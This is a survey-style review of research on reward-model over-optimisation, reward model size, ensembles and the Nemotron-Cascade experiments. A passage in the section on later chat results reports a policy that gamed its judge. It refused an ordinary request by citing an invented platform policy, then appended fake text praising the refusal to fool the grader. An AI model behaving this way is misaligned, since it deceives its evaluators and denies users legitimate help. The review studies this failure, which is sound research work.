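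The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. A caption in the paper labels α/2β as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the height is βd.

Gao and colleagues offer an interpretation of the two coefficients. If the proxy score is the gold score plus an unrelated random error, selecting for high proxy scores partly selects for errors that raise the score. When the gold score and the error are both normally distributed, the share of any proxy gain that also appears in the gold score is the gold score's variance divided by the sum of the two variances, or half when the variances are equal. Such errors make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but never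 make it fall. The researchers connect this slower rise with α.

The gold score can fall only if the proxy is wrong about outputs unlike those it was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The researchers attribute most of β to errors like this.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that the outcome of best-of-N depends only on N and the average quality of outputs at each percentile of the proxy score. With N = 100, the chosen output typically comes from about the top 1% by proxy score, and with N = 10,000, from about the top 0.01%. A proxy that misjudges only the top 0.01% will therefore seem sound until N reaches the thousands.

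### Larger proxies peak higher and later

In both methods, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. For best-of-N, α also changed smoothly, and both coefficients followed roughly logarithmic trends. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, so the fitted curves for all the proxies pass through the same gold score at d = 1, where log d is zero. In these fits, larger proxies score higher only beyond that point, and they stay reliable over a longer distance.

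Invented coefficients show how much a modest fall in β can matter. The table keeps α constant within each method to isolate the effect.

| Invented example | α | β | KL at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, small proxy | 0.6 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| Best-of-N, large proxy | 0.6 | 0.12 | 6.3 | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning, small proxy | 0.3 | 0.15 | 7.4 | 0.41 |
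| Reinforcement learning, large proxy | 0.3 | 0.10 | 54.6 | 0.74 |

For best-of-N, KL depends only on N and equals log N − (N − 1)/N. In the example, the small proxy peaks at N of about 150 and the large one at about 1,400, so reaching a peak 25% higher takes about nine times as many samples. For reinforcement learning, reducing β by a third raises the peak by 81% and moves it to more than seven times the KL. At that KL, the policy trained against the small proxy would be back at its starting gold score of zero. Best-of-N would need about 24 million samples per prompt to lose its whole gain against the small proxy, whereas PPO can lose it by training for too long.

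KL values from the two methods aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same improvement. Lambert puts it at roughly ten times as much in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

The researchers also tried adding a KL penalty to PPO. It did not raise the gold score at any given KL and had the same effect as stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Developers who use a small proxy can therefore avoid the decline in gold score by stopping in time, but they need an independent measure of quality to know when to stop, and the peak score is still lower than with a larger proxy.

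### The effects of more comparisons and a larger policy

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size had a validation loss close to 0.693, the loss from guessing. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Extra training on the same comparisons helped little. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

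The larger proxy reward models did not need many fewer examples than the smaller ones before they started to learn. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be a peculiarity of their setup.

Gao and colleagues found that the size of the policy mattered less than they had expected. They optimised policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against proxies with 12 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but the KL at which the gold score peaked and the gap between proxy and gold scores were almost the same for both policies. The larger policy was therefore no better at exploiting the proxy's faults, which is reassuring for developers who train a large policy with a much smaller reward model, as was done for InstructGPT. However, two policy sizes are too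 few to establish a trend, and both policies were weak by current standards. Gao and colleagues also warn that their laws may break down for systems capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a related result for methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained this way over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. Because the same network acts as both policy and reward model, the result can't show which role benefited from the extra size.

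### How much the labels can teach

Gao and colleagues found that more data raised the gold score, but its effect on α and β was less regular than the effect of size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a formula for it. In their model, the greatest possible gain in gold score grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the furthest the policy may move from its starting point. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit.

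The proof uses a simplified setting in which every possible response has a gold score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the responses is relevant.

K sets a limit because a policy with a KL budget of K can do, at best, roughly as well as picking the best of e^K random responses. The best of n draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log n) above the average. With n = e^K, this is σ√(2K). The formal proof reaches the same limit through an inequality about relative entropy.

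M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. Since the scores are independent, the labels carry no information about any other response, and picking one of those gives only an average result. At best, the policy picks the top response among the roughly 2pM relevant ones in the data, which limits the gain to σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

To show that a policy can come close to these limits, Aouad and colleagues choose about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which takes about M comparisons and reveals their full ranking. A policy that picks the highest-ranked relevant response, as far as its KL budget allows, gains at least about 71% (1/√2) of the upper limit when M and K are large. They prove that the gain grows at the same rate when the labels are noisy.

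Because of the logarithm, the returns from extra comparisons diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises √log M from 2.53 to 3.55, or by 40%. Doubling it from its value at 600 would take 600⁴ comparisons, about 130 billion. The percentage depends on p. If only 0.5% of responses are relevant to a given prompt, the full expression, which includes p, roughly doubles over the same range. The formula also implies that the KL budget should grow with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the labels, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

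Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold evaluator and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A separate language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt. The datasets ranged from two prompts to all 1,000. The researchers then applied best-of-N, with N up to 8,192, to 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score for each amount of data.

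For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a curve of the form a + b√log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for one in M. But a curve in log M accounted for 99.0%, and there was no statistically significant difference between its fit and that of √log M. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better. The evidence for the square root comes from the two larger proxies, for which √log M fitted significantly better when the labels were free of noise. With either curve, each doubling of the data adds little, and the close fit from 600 comparisons upwards makes a flat start below 2,000, like the one Gao and colleagues saw, unlikely.

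The researchers fitted a and b separately for each proxy, so the quality of the fit shows how regularly the gold score grows at each size, not which size is best. The theoretical limit from M applies to any method of using the labels, so it is the same for larger and smaller proxies. A larger proxy can get closer to the limit by learning more from the same comparisons, but it can't exceed it.

This ceiling depends on the assumption that a comparison carries no information about responses outside it, which is false for real reward models. The 128 test prompts were all new, so every gain in the experiment came from generalising to responses that the labels did not cover. The result therefore supports the shape of the curve more than the mechanism in the proof. The WorldPM results suggest that a larger pretrained network also has factual knowledge that the labels don't have to supply. Labels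 limit a reward model more when it has to learn the labellers' particular tastes, since pretraining gives it only a general idea of those.

### Several small reward models in place of a large one

The pretrained language model needed for a larger reward model may not exist or may cost too much to train. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, instead fine-tuned the same pretrained model five times. All five copies learned from the same comparisons, but each in a different order and with a different random starting point for the regression head. The researchers combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

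Suppose four of the reward models give an answer a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give another answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 2 to 1.5, but the second has the higher minimum, 1.5 to 1. The second also ranks higher if half the variance is subtracted from the mean, because the first answer's variance of 4 lowers its score to 0 while the second stays at 1.5. Using the minimum or the variance penalty protects the policy from a fault in a single reward model, and using the mean alone protects it only partly.

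The gold evaluator in this study had 7 billion parameters, the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and the policy had 1.4 billion. To imitate disagreement between people, Coste and colleagues mislabelled 25% of the comparisons in some experiments. With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-N, the ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when a quarter were wrong. With the noisy labels, taking the mean still led to over-optimisation, but the other two methods did not. Under PPO, the ensembles also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation completely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered the policy's final score.

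The table shows how often the gold evaluator preferred answers obtained with an ensemble to those obtained with a single reward model of the same size, so 50% would mean no difference. All these proxies learned from the noisy labels.

| Ensemble method in Coste and colleagues | Best-of-N, 7M | Best-of-N, 44M | Best-of-N, 1.3B | PPO, 7M | PPO, 44M | PPO, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 57.7% | 57.8% | 72.3% | 50.8% | 60.2% | 56.2% |
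| Lowest score | 58.8% | 58.3% | 71.2% | 57.9% | 62.2% | 62.9% |
| Mean with variance penalty | 61.3% | 58.2% | 73.8% | 59.0% | 63.0% | 63.1% |

The benefit of an ensemble did not shrink as the reward models grew, and for best-of-N it was largest at 1.3 billion parameters. Developers can therefore benefit from combining ensembles with larger reward models. Under PPO, policies changed more slowly when trained with the 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, so Coste and colleagues trained those policies for 6,000 steps instead of 3,000.

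These comparisons do not show that five small reward models are better than one large one. Five 44-million-parameter models have a total of 220 million parameters, far fewer than the next size tested. In *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a reader asked Leo Gao (leogao) whether ten reward models with 10 million parameters would do better than one with 100 million. Gao guessed that a simple ensemble would do "a lot worse", but had run few such experiments. An ensemble avoids the compute needed to pretrain a larger model but not the compute needed to use one, because all five members have to score every output. Five 1.3-billion-parameter models take about as much compute per output as a single model with 6.5 billion.

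An ensemble also can't detect a fault that all its members share, and members with the same pretrained base and the same labels are likely to share many. Developers can correct such faults by stopping partway through training, collecting new comparisons of the policy's current outputs, and training a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the effect. If α and β stay the same and each of k rounds covers an equal distance, the final gold score is d(α − β log d + β log k), so the peak is k times as high and k times as far from the start. This is an extrapolation from single-round experiments, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become too short.

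Coste and colleagues also reproduced the effect of reward model size with openly available models, so the original result is unlikely to be specific to GPT-3. Their individual runs were less predictable than the averages. Among five 44-million-parameter reward models that differed only in their random seeds, the one with the highest validation loss did not over-optimise, while others with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that two reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust, whatever their size. This may hold on average across several seeds, but a developer who trains only one reward model can't rely on it.

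### How far a gold evaluator can stand in for people

Unlike a gold evaluator, people don't give the same verdict every time. Random disagreement is the easier part of this difference to simulate. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with noise that changed 33.6% of the labels and was designed to fall mostly on pairs with similar gold scores. The curves kept their shape but fit the data slightly less closely. Coste and colleagues found that noise made over-optimisation easier to see. The main findings therefore do not depend on perfectly consistent labels.

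Collecting more labels averages out random errors but not errors that most labellers share. If most labellers are fooled by confident wrong answers, more labels will train the reward model to prefer such answers more reliably. The simulated experiments leave out this problem because the gold evaluator's verdict is correct by definition. In the post about the paper, leogao wrote that the mismatch between labels and what people really want "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty of outer alignment", the problem of giving an AI system the right goal.

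The published examples include mistakes by the gold evaluator. For the riddle about the thing full of holes, the best of 30,000 answers was a pothole, which "allows water to penetrate its cavity". The gold evaluator scored this answer 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it had given to the sponge. An answer like this counts as an improvement on the averaged curves.

Coste and colleagues print answers to a request for the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained with PPO against a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub, a plain case of over-optimisation. The policy trained against an ensemble with the variance penalty wrote more varied prose, but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. Two examples can't show how common such errors are, but they show that a policy can look better in these experiments while getting the facts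 wrong.

A gold evaluator can also share the proxies' biases. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared different reward models' scores for one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, and found that reward models seem to inherit peculiar biases from their pretrained base. If the gold evaluator and a proxy both overrate the same kind of answer, a policy can exploit this without lowering the gold score, so the experiment will show less over-optimisation than people would notice.

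The choice of evaluator can change which method performs better. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) tested a version of best-of-N that favours outputs similar to the policy's other outputs. This version beat ordinary best-of-N except when the proxy and the gold evaluator were highly correlated, as with SHP-Large and SHP-XL.

Gao and colleagues built their proxies and their gold evaluator on the same GPT-3 architecture, so as the proxies approached 6 billion parameters, they may have come to share the evaluator's faults as well as its good judgement. Part of the benefit of size would then be a growing similarity to one particular model, which would not help a human reader. This similarity is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the replication by Coste and colleagues used Pythia proxies and an evaluator that a different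 project, AlpacaFarm, had trained on human preferences. Aouad and colleagues also used different model families, with Qwen proxies and a Llama evaluator.

The method also has an upper limit, because the evaluator must be more capable than the proxies for its judgements to serve as the truth. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator for the smaller policies and proxies, but switched to GPT-4.1 Nano when these reached about 3 billion parameters. Raychev and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter evaluator for proxies of up to 14 billion. Researchers can't test the largest available reward model this way, because they have no larger one to evaluate it.

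Lambert describes how Anthropic's researchers avoided the need for a larger evaluator. They split their human comparisons in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one model and graded it with the other. The labels come from people, and both models can be as large as the developer can afford. A policy that exploits an accident of one half of the data will score badly with the second model. But the two models start from the same kind of network and learn from the same pool of labellers, so a fault from either source will go undetected.

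## Larger reward models in chat and in reasoning tasks

Developers who train a chat model have no gold evaluator. They fine-tune the policy against a reward model trained on real preference data, then test the policy on benchmarks. Two experiments from 2024 varied the size of the reward model. Both found that a larger reward model improved the policy's mathematics but did little for open-ended conversation, and one found that it made conversation worse. Later work has confirmed the gain in mathematics, but the result for conversation now looks less certain.

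### The experiments of 2024

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. They tested each on RewardBench, used it to pick the best of 16 answers, and trained a 13-billion-parameter policy against it with PPO. Among the reward models trained on UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons based on GPT-4's ratings, the larger one did better on RewardBench and at picking answers, but most of that advantage disappeared in the policy trained with PPO. A larger reward model raised the policy's mathematics scores by up to 5% but barely changed its scores in other categories, such as truthfulness and instruction following. Better preference data improved those two by up to 8%.

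The coding scores in this study are hard to compare because Ivison and colleagues measured them in two ways. In the best-of-16 test, the selected program had to work. After PPO, a problem counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked, which can hide an improvement. If training raised a policy's chance of writing a working program from 30% to 50% per attempt, the chance that at least one of ten works would rise only from 97.2% to 99.9%. The researchers also used a weaker KL penalty with the 70-billion-parameter reward model, so size was not the only difference between the PPO runs.

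Hou and colleagues trained reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same data, and used each to fine-tune a 9-billion-parameter policy. For each prompt, the policy wrote 4 or 16 answers, and the update used all of them. The table shows the results with PPO. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

| Reward model in Hou and colleagues | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
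|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before PPO) | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| 9 billion, 4 answers per prompt | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| 32 billion, 4 answers per prompt | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| 9 billion, 16 answers per prompt | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion, 16 answers per prompt | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 | 53.6 |

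With four answers per prompt, the larger reward model increased the average gain from training from 1.6 points to 2.8. With 16 answers, it increased the gain from 2.3 points to 2.9. The larger reward model also led to higher averages with GRPO, by 1.6 points with four answers and 0.8 with 16. These differences are small, but all four comparisons favour the larger model, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

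Using a larger reward model was also a better use of compute than generating more answers. Generating 16 answers instead of four raised the average with the small reward model to 53.0, still below the 53.5 reached with the large one and four answers. Quadrupling the number of answers quadruples the compute needed to write and score them. The larger reward model has about 3.6 times as many parameters, but it adds compute only to the scoring.

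The benefit did not extend to every test. On MMLU, the policy trained against the larger reward model scored lower, and the gap grew with more answers per prompt. Hou and colleagues point out that MMLU depends mostly on what a policy learned in pretraining. More surprisingly, the policy trained against the smaller reward model did clearly better on AlignBench, a set of open-ended requests in Chinese from which the researchers had removed the mathematics and reasoning questions.

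### Why best-of-N gains more than training

Hou and colleagues also used their reward models for best-of-N on the reasoning tasks, and the improvement was considerably larger than with PPO. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in programming. Replacing a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model with an 8-billion-parameter one raised the best-of-8 score by 6.0 points, from 38.2 to 44.2, but raised the trained policy's average score by only 3.2, from 35.4 to 38.6.

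Part of the gap comes from how best-of-N works. If a policy solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, sixteen attempts will include at least one correct answer 99.7% of the time, and a reward model that always identifies a correct answer will raise the score to that level. A trained policy has to produce the answer in a single attempt, without the reward model's help. Hou and colleagues also had their policies output the most likely next token at each step, which can conceal progress. If training doubles the probability of the right answer from 20% to 40%, but one wrong answer still has a probability of 45%, the policy will usually still give the wrong one.

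This also helps explain why a larger reward model helps less in training than in best-of-N. In best-of-N, the reward model scores answers to the test questions, so its accuracy on them can directly affect the result. During training, it scores answers to other questions, and the test result improves only if the policy learns something from those scores that carries over. A 32-billion-parameter reward model may correctly score proofs that a 9-billion-parameter policy can't learn to write reliably.

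Training the policy also gives the reward model less familiar outputs to judge. In best-of-N, the outputs always come from the original policy, which in Hou and colleagues' experiment was similar to the models that wrote the reward model's training data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that some reward models did well at best-of-N but poorly in PPO. These reward models either had a different base model from the policy's or were trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. Either mismatch therefore seems to matter more in training than in best-of-N selection.

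Hou and colleagues saw signs of this gap between reward and quality. As they trained on more than 200,000 prompts, the reward rose steadily, but scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench rose quickly at first and then nearly levelled off. They conclude that both the reward model and the optimisation method may need to improve, though a larger reward model can help only with the first.

### Whether larger reward models overfit noisy preferences

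To explain the AlignBench result, Hou and colleagues suggest that a larger reward model tends to overfit noise in the preference labels. With more parameters, it can memorise more individual comparisons, including those where the annotator made a mistake or chose almost at random. It might then give high scores to answers with features that appeared in the preferred answers by accident. Correctness labels for mathematics contain fewer such errors, which would explain why the larger reward model still helped on reasoning tasks.

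The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. They could have compared each reward model's accuracy on its training pairs with its accuracy on held-out pairs, since overfitting should widen the gap. They could also have reversed a growing share of the labels to see whether the 32-billion-parameter model deteriorated faster.

Other experiments give limited support to the idea that larger reward models overfit preference noise. If they generally did, their accuracy on held-out human choices should fall as they grow, but it rose slowly in the Skywork series and in Anthropic's experiments. Wang and colleagues trained their WorldPM models on each pair only once, which left less opportunity to memorise individual labels. Their larger models still showed no clear improvement on subjective preferences, so something other than memorised noise can keep larger models from improving.

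Style is one alternative explanation to overfitting. Wang and colleagues found that larger reward models rely less on length, which can lower their scores on tests that favour long answers. A language model grades AlignBench, and such models often give longer answers higher scores. The smaller reward model may therefore have trained the policy to write in a style that scores well with the grader. Hou and colleagues did not report answer lengths for the two reward models separately or correct the AlignBench scores for length, so their results can't distinguish this explanation from overfitting.

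Over-optimisation is another possibility. AlignBench scores dropped significantly when the policy wrote 16 answers per prompt, although the same change helped on most reasoning tasks. The reward also rose faster with more answers per prompt, so the policy may have had more opportunity to exploit errors in how the reward model judged conversation. Over-optimisation alone would not explain why the larger reward model did worse, because larger proxies usually tolerated more optimisation in the experiments with gold evaluators.

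### Judging correctness and judging preference

Hou and colleagues' two results become easier to reconcile once one looks at how they trained their reward models. About 40% of the training data was open-ended chat, for which the models learned from preferred and rejected answers with the Bradley-Terry loss. The remaining 60% was mathematics and programming, for which each answer carried a label of right or wrong. For those answers, the loss was

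loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and r is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. The better results on MATH therefore show that a larger network learned to recognise correct solutions. They say little about whether it learned finer human preferences.

This matches the WorldPM results, where a larger network's extra knowledge helped it recognise right answers much more than it helped it predict users' votes. Knowing mathematics doesn't help a model predict whether a person wants a brief answer or a detailed one.

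The two kinds of judgement still overlap, because people usually prefer correct answers. Wang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on 800,000 pairs from different sources. One trained only on votes from StackExchange's mathematics board predicted Chatbot Arena votes with 62.9% accuracy, compared with 62.8% for one trained on pairs from across StackExchange. Mathematics voters seem to value some of the same things as people who chat with language models, such as clear explanations. A larger reward model can therefore improve a chat policy by recognising accurate answers, even if it learns nothing more about taste.

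Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence on correctness in *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* They trained AutoTool, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and decides each time whether to zoom in. A program first checks whether AutoTool's answer is identical to the reference answer. If it isn't, a general-purpose language model decides whether the two mean the same thing. The researchers compared four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes in this role. V* and HRbench test the perception of small details in high-resolution images.

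| Model checking the answers in Ma and colleagues | V* | HRbench, 4K images | HRbench, 8K images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 69.1 | 69.6 | 63.0 |
| 7 billion | 80.1 | 73.1 | 68.0 |
| 14 billion | 85.9 | 75.1 | 72.1 |
| 32 billion | 88.0 | 76.0 | 73.3 |
| 72 billion | 90.1 | 76.9 | 74.0 |

Every increase in the reward model's size improved the policy on all three tests. Most of the improvement came at the smaller sizes, and the step from 7 to 14 billion parameters accounts for more than half of the 10-point rise on V*. V* has only 191 questions, so the last step, from 88.0 to 90.1, amounts to four more correct answers. The smaller but consistent gains on HRbench make it less likely that the trend is an accident of one test.

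The size of the effect is surprising because the task looks easy. The checking model only has to recognise, for example, that "tan" and "The countertop is tan" agree, without examining the image or working out the answer. Ma and colleagues attribute the improvement to more accurate feedback from larger models, but do not report how often each model was wrong.

AutoTool's reward rules may have magnified these errors. With the two modes in balance, a correct answer after zooming in receives 0.8 for accuracy and 1.2 for good use of the tool, or 2.0 in total. A wrong answer after zooming in receives -0.6. If the checking model rejects a correct answer, the reward falls by 2.6, and training makes the policy less likely to zoom in.

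This experiment supports using a larger model to check answers, but it is weak evidence about reward models in the usual sense. The Qwen models had no training on preference pairs for this task, and they had a reference answer, while Hou and colleagues' reward models had to judge mathematics without one.

CodeScaler is closer to an ordinary reward model. Each of its training pairs contains a program that passed every test and a program that failed at least one, and it scores new programs without running them. The researchers used it to train an 8-billion-parameter policy that averaged 25.0 on four programming benchmarks before training. Reward models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters raised the average to 35.4, 37.2 and 38.6. Using test results as the reward raised it to 37.0, which is 1.6 points lower than with the largest reward model. The researchers attribute this difference to the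 reward model's finer scores, since a test result is only a pass or a fail.

The smallest CodeScaler model still produced most of the improvement, and its training data mattered more than its size. With the general-purpose Skywork reward model, which has 8 billion parameters, the policy scored only 29.3. It scored 6.1 points higher with the 1.7-billion-parameter CodeScaler model. Some of that difference may come from CodeScaler's other features, such as a check that rejects programs with invalid syntax.

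### Later results in open-ended chat

Later experiments have not confirmed that a smaller reward model is better for conversation. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), policies trained with larger reward models did better on the chat benchmark ArenaHard and in mathematics.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as a gold evaluator to score answers to general chat instructions from 0 to 9. They trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict these scores, then used GRPO to train three different policies against each judge. Among judges that gave a score without reasoning first, larger ones generally led to a higher peak in quality and delayed reward hacking, but none prevented it. By the end of training, most policies received the maximum score from their own judge, while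 the gold evaluator's scores had fallen sharply.

A single model supplied all the labels in this experiment, without random sampling, so there was none of the disagreement found among human annotators. The benefit of larger judges is therefore compatible with Hou and colleagues' suggestion that noise in human labels was the problem. It also shows that a larger reward model can help even though chat is open-ended.

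Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to do much better. An 8-billion-parameter policy based on Llama 3.1 kept improving by the gold evaluator's standard when trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, but collapsed when trained with a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason. Yet before policy training, the two judges agreed with the gold evaluator to a similar degree, with scores of 85.9 and 87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement.

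The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs and found that the successful policy had learned to deceive the evaluator, using the same strategy each time. For example, when asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to succeed, it refused, citing a platform policy. It then added text that imitated the end of its response, praised the refusal and invented a rule against the request.

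The trick also worked on a different judge. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares answers, the policy scored 89.6%, above several much stronger models. A refusal would satisfy few people who had asked for help with their habits. The main evidence on whether larger reward models improve chat comes from benchmarks of this kind, such as AlignBench and ArenaHard, which both depend on language model judges. Without human ratings, it is hard to tell whether the conflicting results reflect differences in the reward models or in what the judges score highly.

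### Larger policies gain less

Hou and colleagues also kept the reward model fixed and varied the size of the policy. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters. They describe this as inverse scaling and suggest that inaccurate rewards may be one reason RLHF benefits so little from more compute.

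A reward model much smaller than the policy may struggle to rank the policy's answers, since Anthropic's researchers found that reward models were less accurate when both answers in a pair were good. However, Hou and colleagues saw the gain shrink with a 200-billion-parameter reward model too, so a mismatch in size can't be the whole explanation.

The CodeScaler experiments suggest that much of the decline would occur even with accurate rewards. With rewards from verified tests instead of a reward model, an 8-billion-parameter policy improved by 12.1 points and a 14-billion-parameter policy by 7.3. The larger policy had started 6.8 points higher. It could already solve many of the problems that the smaller one learned to solve in training, and the rest were probably harder.

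A larger policy can gain less without ending up worse, since it also starts from a higher score. But it may need closer supervision. Raychev and colleagues tested four policy sizes on fiction writing against judges that reasoned first. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 steps, compared with 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy.

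## Reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters in Nemotron-Cascade

In December 2025, NVIDIA's researchers described how they chose a reward model for Nemotron-Cascade, a family of language models for chat and reasoning. They trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and used each to fine-tune the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest reward model produced the best chat policy. The policy trained with the smallest raised its score largely by writing longer answers.

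### Training the reward models and the policy

*Nemotron-Cascade* reports that the training data consisted of 82,000 preference pairs, about 46,000 of them from HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, two public collections of annotated comparisons. The researchers added synthetic pairs in which the stronger model's answer is off-topic. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite a prompt so that it asked for something slightly different. A newer, stronger version of DeepSeek-V3 then answered the rewritten prompt, and the older version answered the original. The older version's answer counted as preferred because it addressed the original prompt, so a reward model that relies on polish will get these pairs wrong.

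All four candidates were scalar reward models that started from Qwen2.5-Instruct. Their accuracy on RewardBench rose with size, but the starting model also mattered. A 14-billion-parameter reward model based on the newer Qwen3, with its reasoning mode switched off, scored 91.7, slightly below the 7-billion Qwen2.5 model. The researchers suspect that Qwen3's focus on mathematics and programming made it a worse basis for predicting preferences. They also started one 72-billion model from WorldPM, which had already been trained on 15 million preference pairs. That model led early in training but finished about a point behind the one that started from Qwen2.5-Instruct.

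Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, had already trained the policy on mathematics and programming problems, with rewards from answer keys and test cases. In the next stage, NVIDIA trained it using GRPO, with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. The reward model scored only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. The prompts came from the reward model's training data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable. NVIDIA excluded mathematics and competitive programming prompts, for which answer keys and tests give more reliable rewards.

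### How ArenaHard separates substance from style

The researchers tested chat quality with ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests. According to the benchmark's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the requests come from Chatbot Arena, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model, by default an early version of GPT-4. The score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins.

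A model can win some of these comparisons through presentation alone. LMSYS (2024), the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, introduced style control to correct for this. Like the correction in the WorldPM study, it accounts for length, headings, bold text and lists. In simplified form, it fits

P(answer A wins) = σ(difference in quality + w × difference in style)

to the recorded verdicts, then sets the style difference to zero. Suppose a policy wins 60% of its comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and the longer answers it writes account for 0.30 of that. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%.

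When LMSYS applied style control to Chatbot Arena, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. People's votes therefore depend on style too, but language model judges seem to favour length more than people do. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrected an automatic benchmark for length, and the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

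Style control corrects only for the features it measures. A confident tone or an invented justification can still sway the judge, as happened when refusals fooled GPT-4.1 on a later version of ArenaHard. A higher style-controlled score is good evidence that a policy isn't winning through length, but it doesn't replace human ratings.

### Chat, mathematics and code

The table puts each reward model's accuracy on RewardBench beside its effect on the policy. The hard chat pairs are a category within RewardBench.

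| Reward model | RewardBench, overall | RewardBench, hard chat | Effect on the 7-billion policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 92.0 | 85.1 | Large gap between ArenaHard scores with and without style control; outputs grew longer |
| 14 billion | 93.2 | 87.7 | Lower style-controlled ArenaHard score than with 72 billion |
| 32 billion | 93.6 | 89.0 | Lower style-controlled ArenaHard score than with 72 billion |
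| 72 billion | 95.2 | 89.7 | Highest style-controlled ArenaHard score; lengths much more stable; AIME 2025 accuracy about 3% higher than with 7 billion |

The 72-billion-parameter reward model made about 40% fewer errors on RewardBench than the 7-billion model, although a higher RewardBench score did not always bring a higher ArenaHard score. When a policy was trained with the 7-billion model, its reward rose as its outputs grew longer, and it scored noticeably lower on ArenaHard under style control. Nemotron-Cascade concludes that smaller reward models score responses more on style than on overall quality. This fits the earlier results from WorldPM and Skywork, in which larger reward models relied less on presentation, and shows that a reward model's reliance on presentation can affect the policy trained with it.

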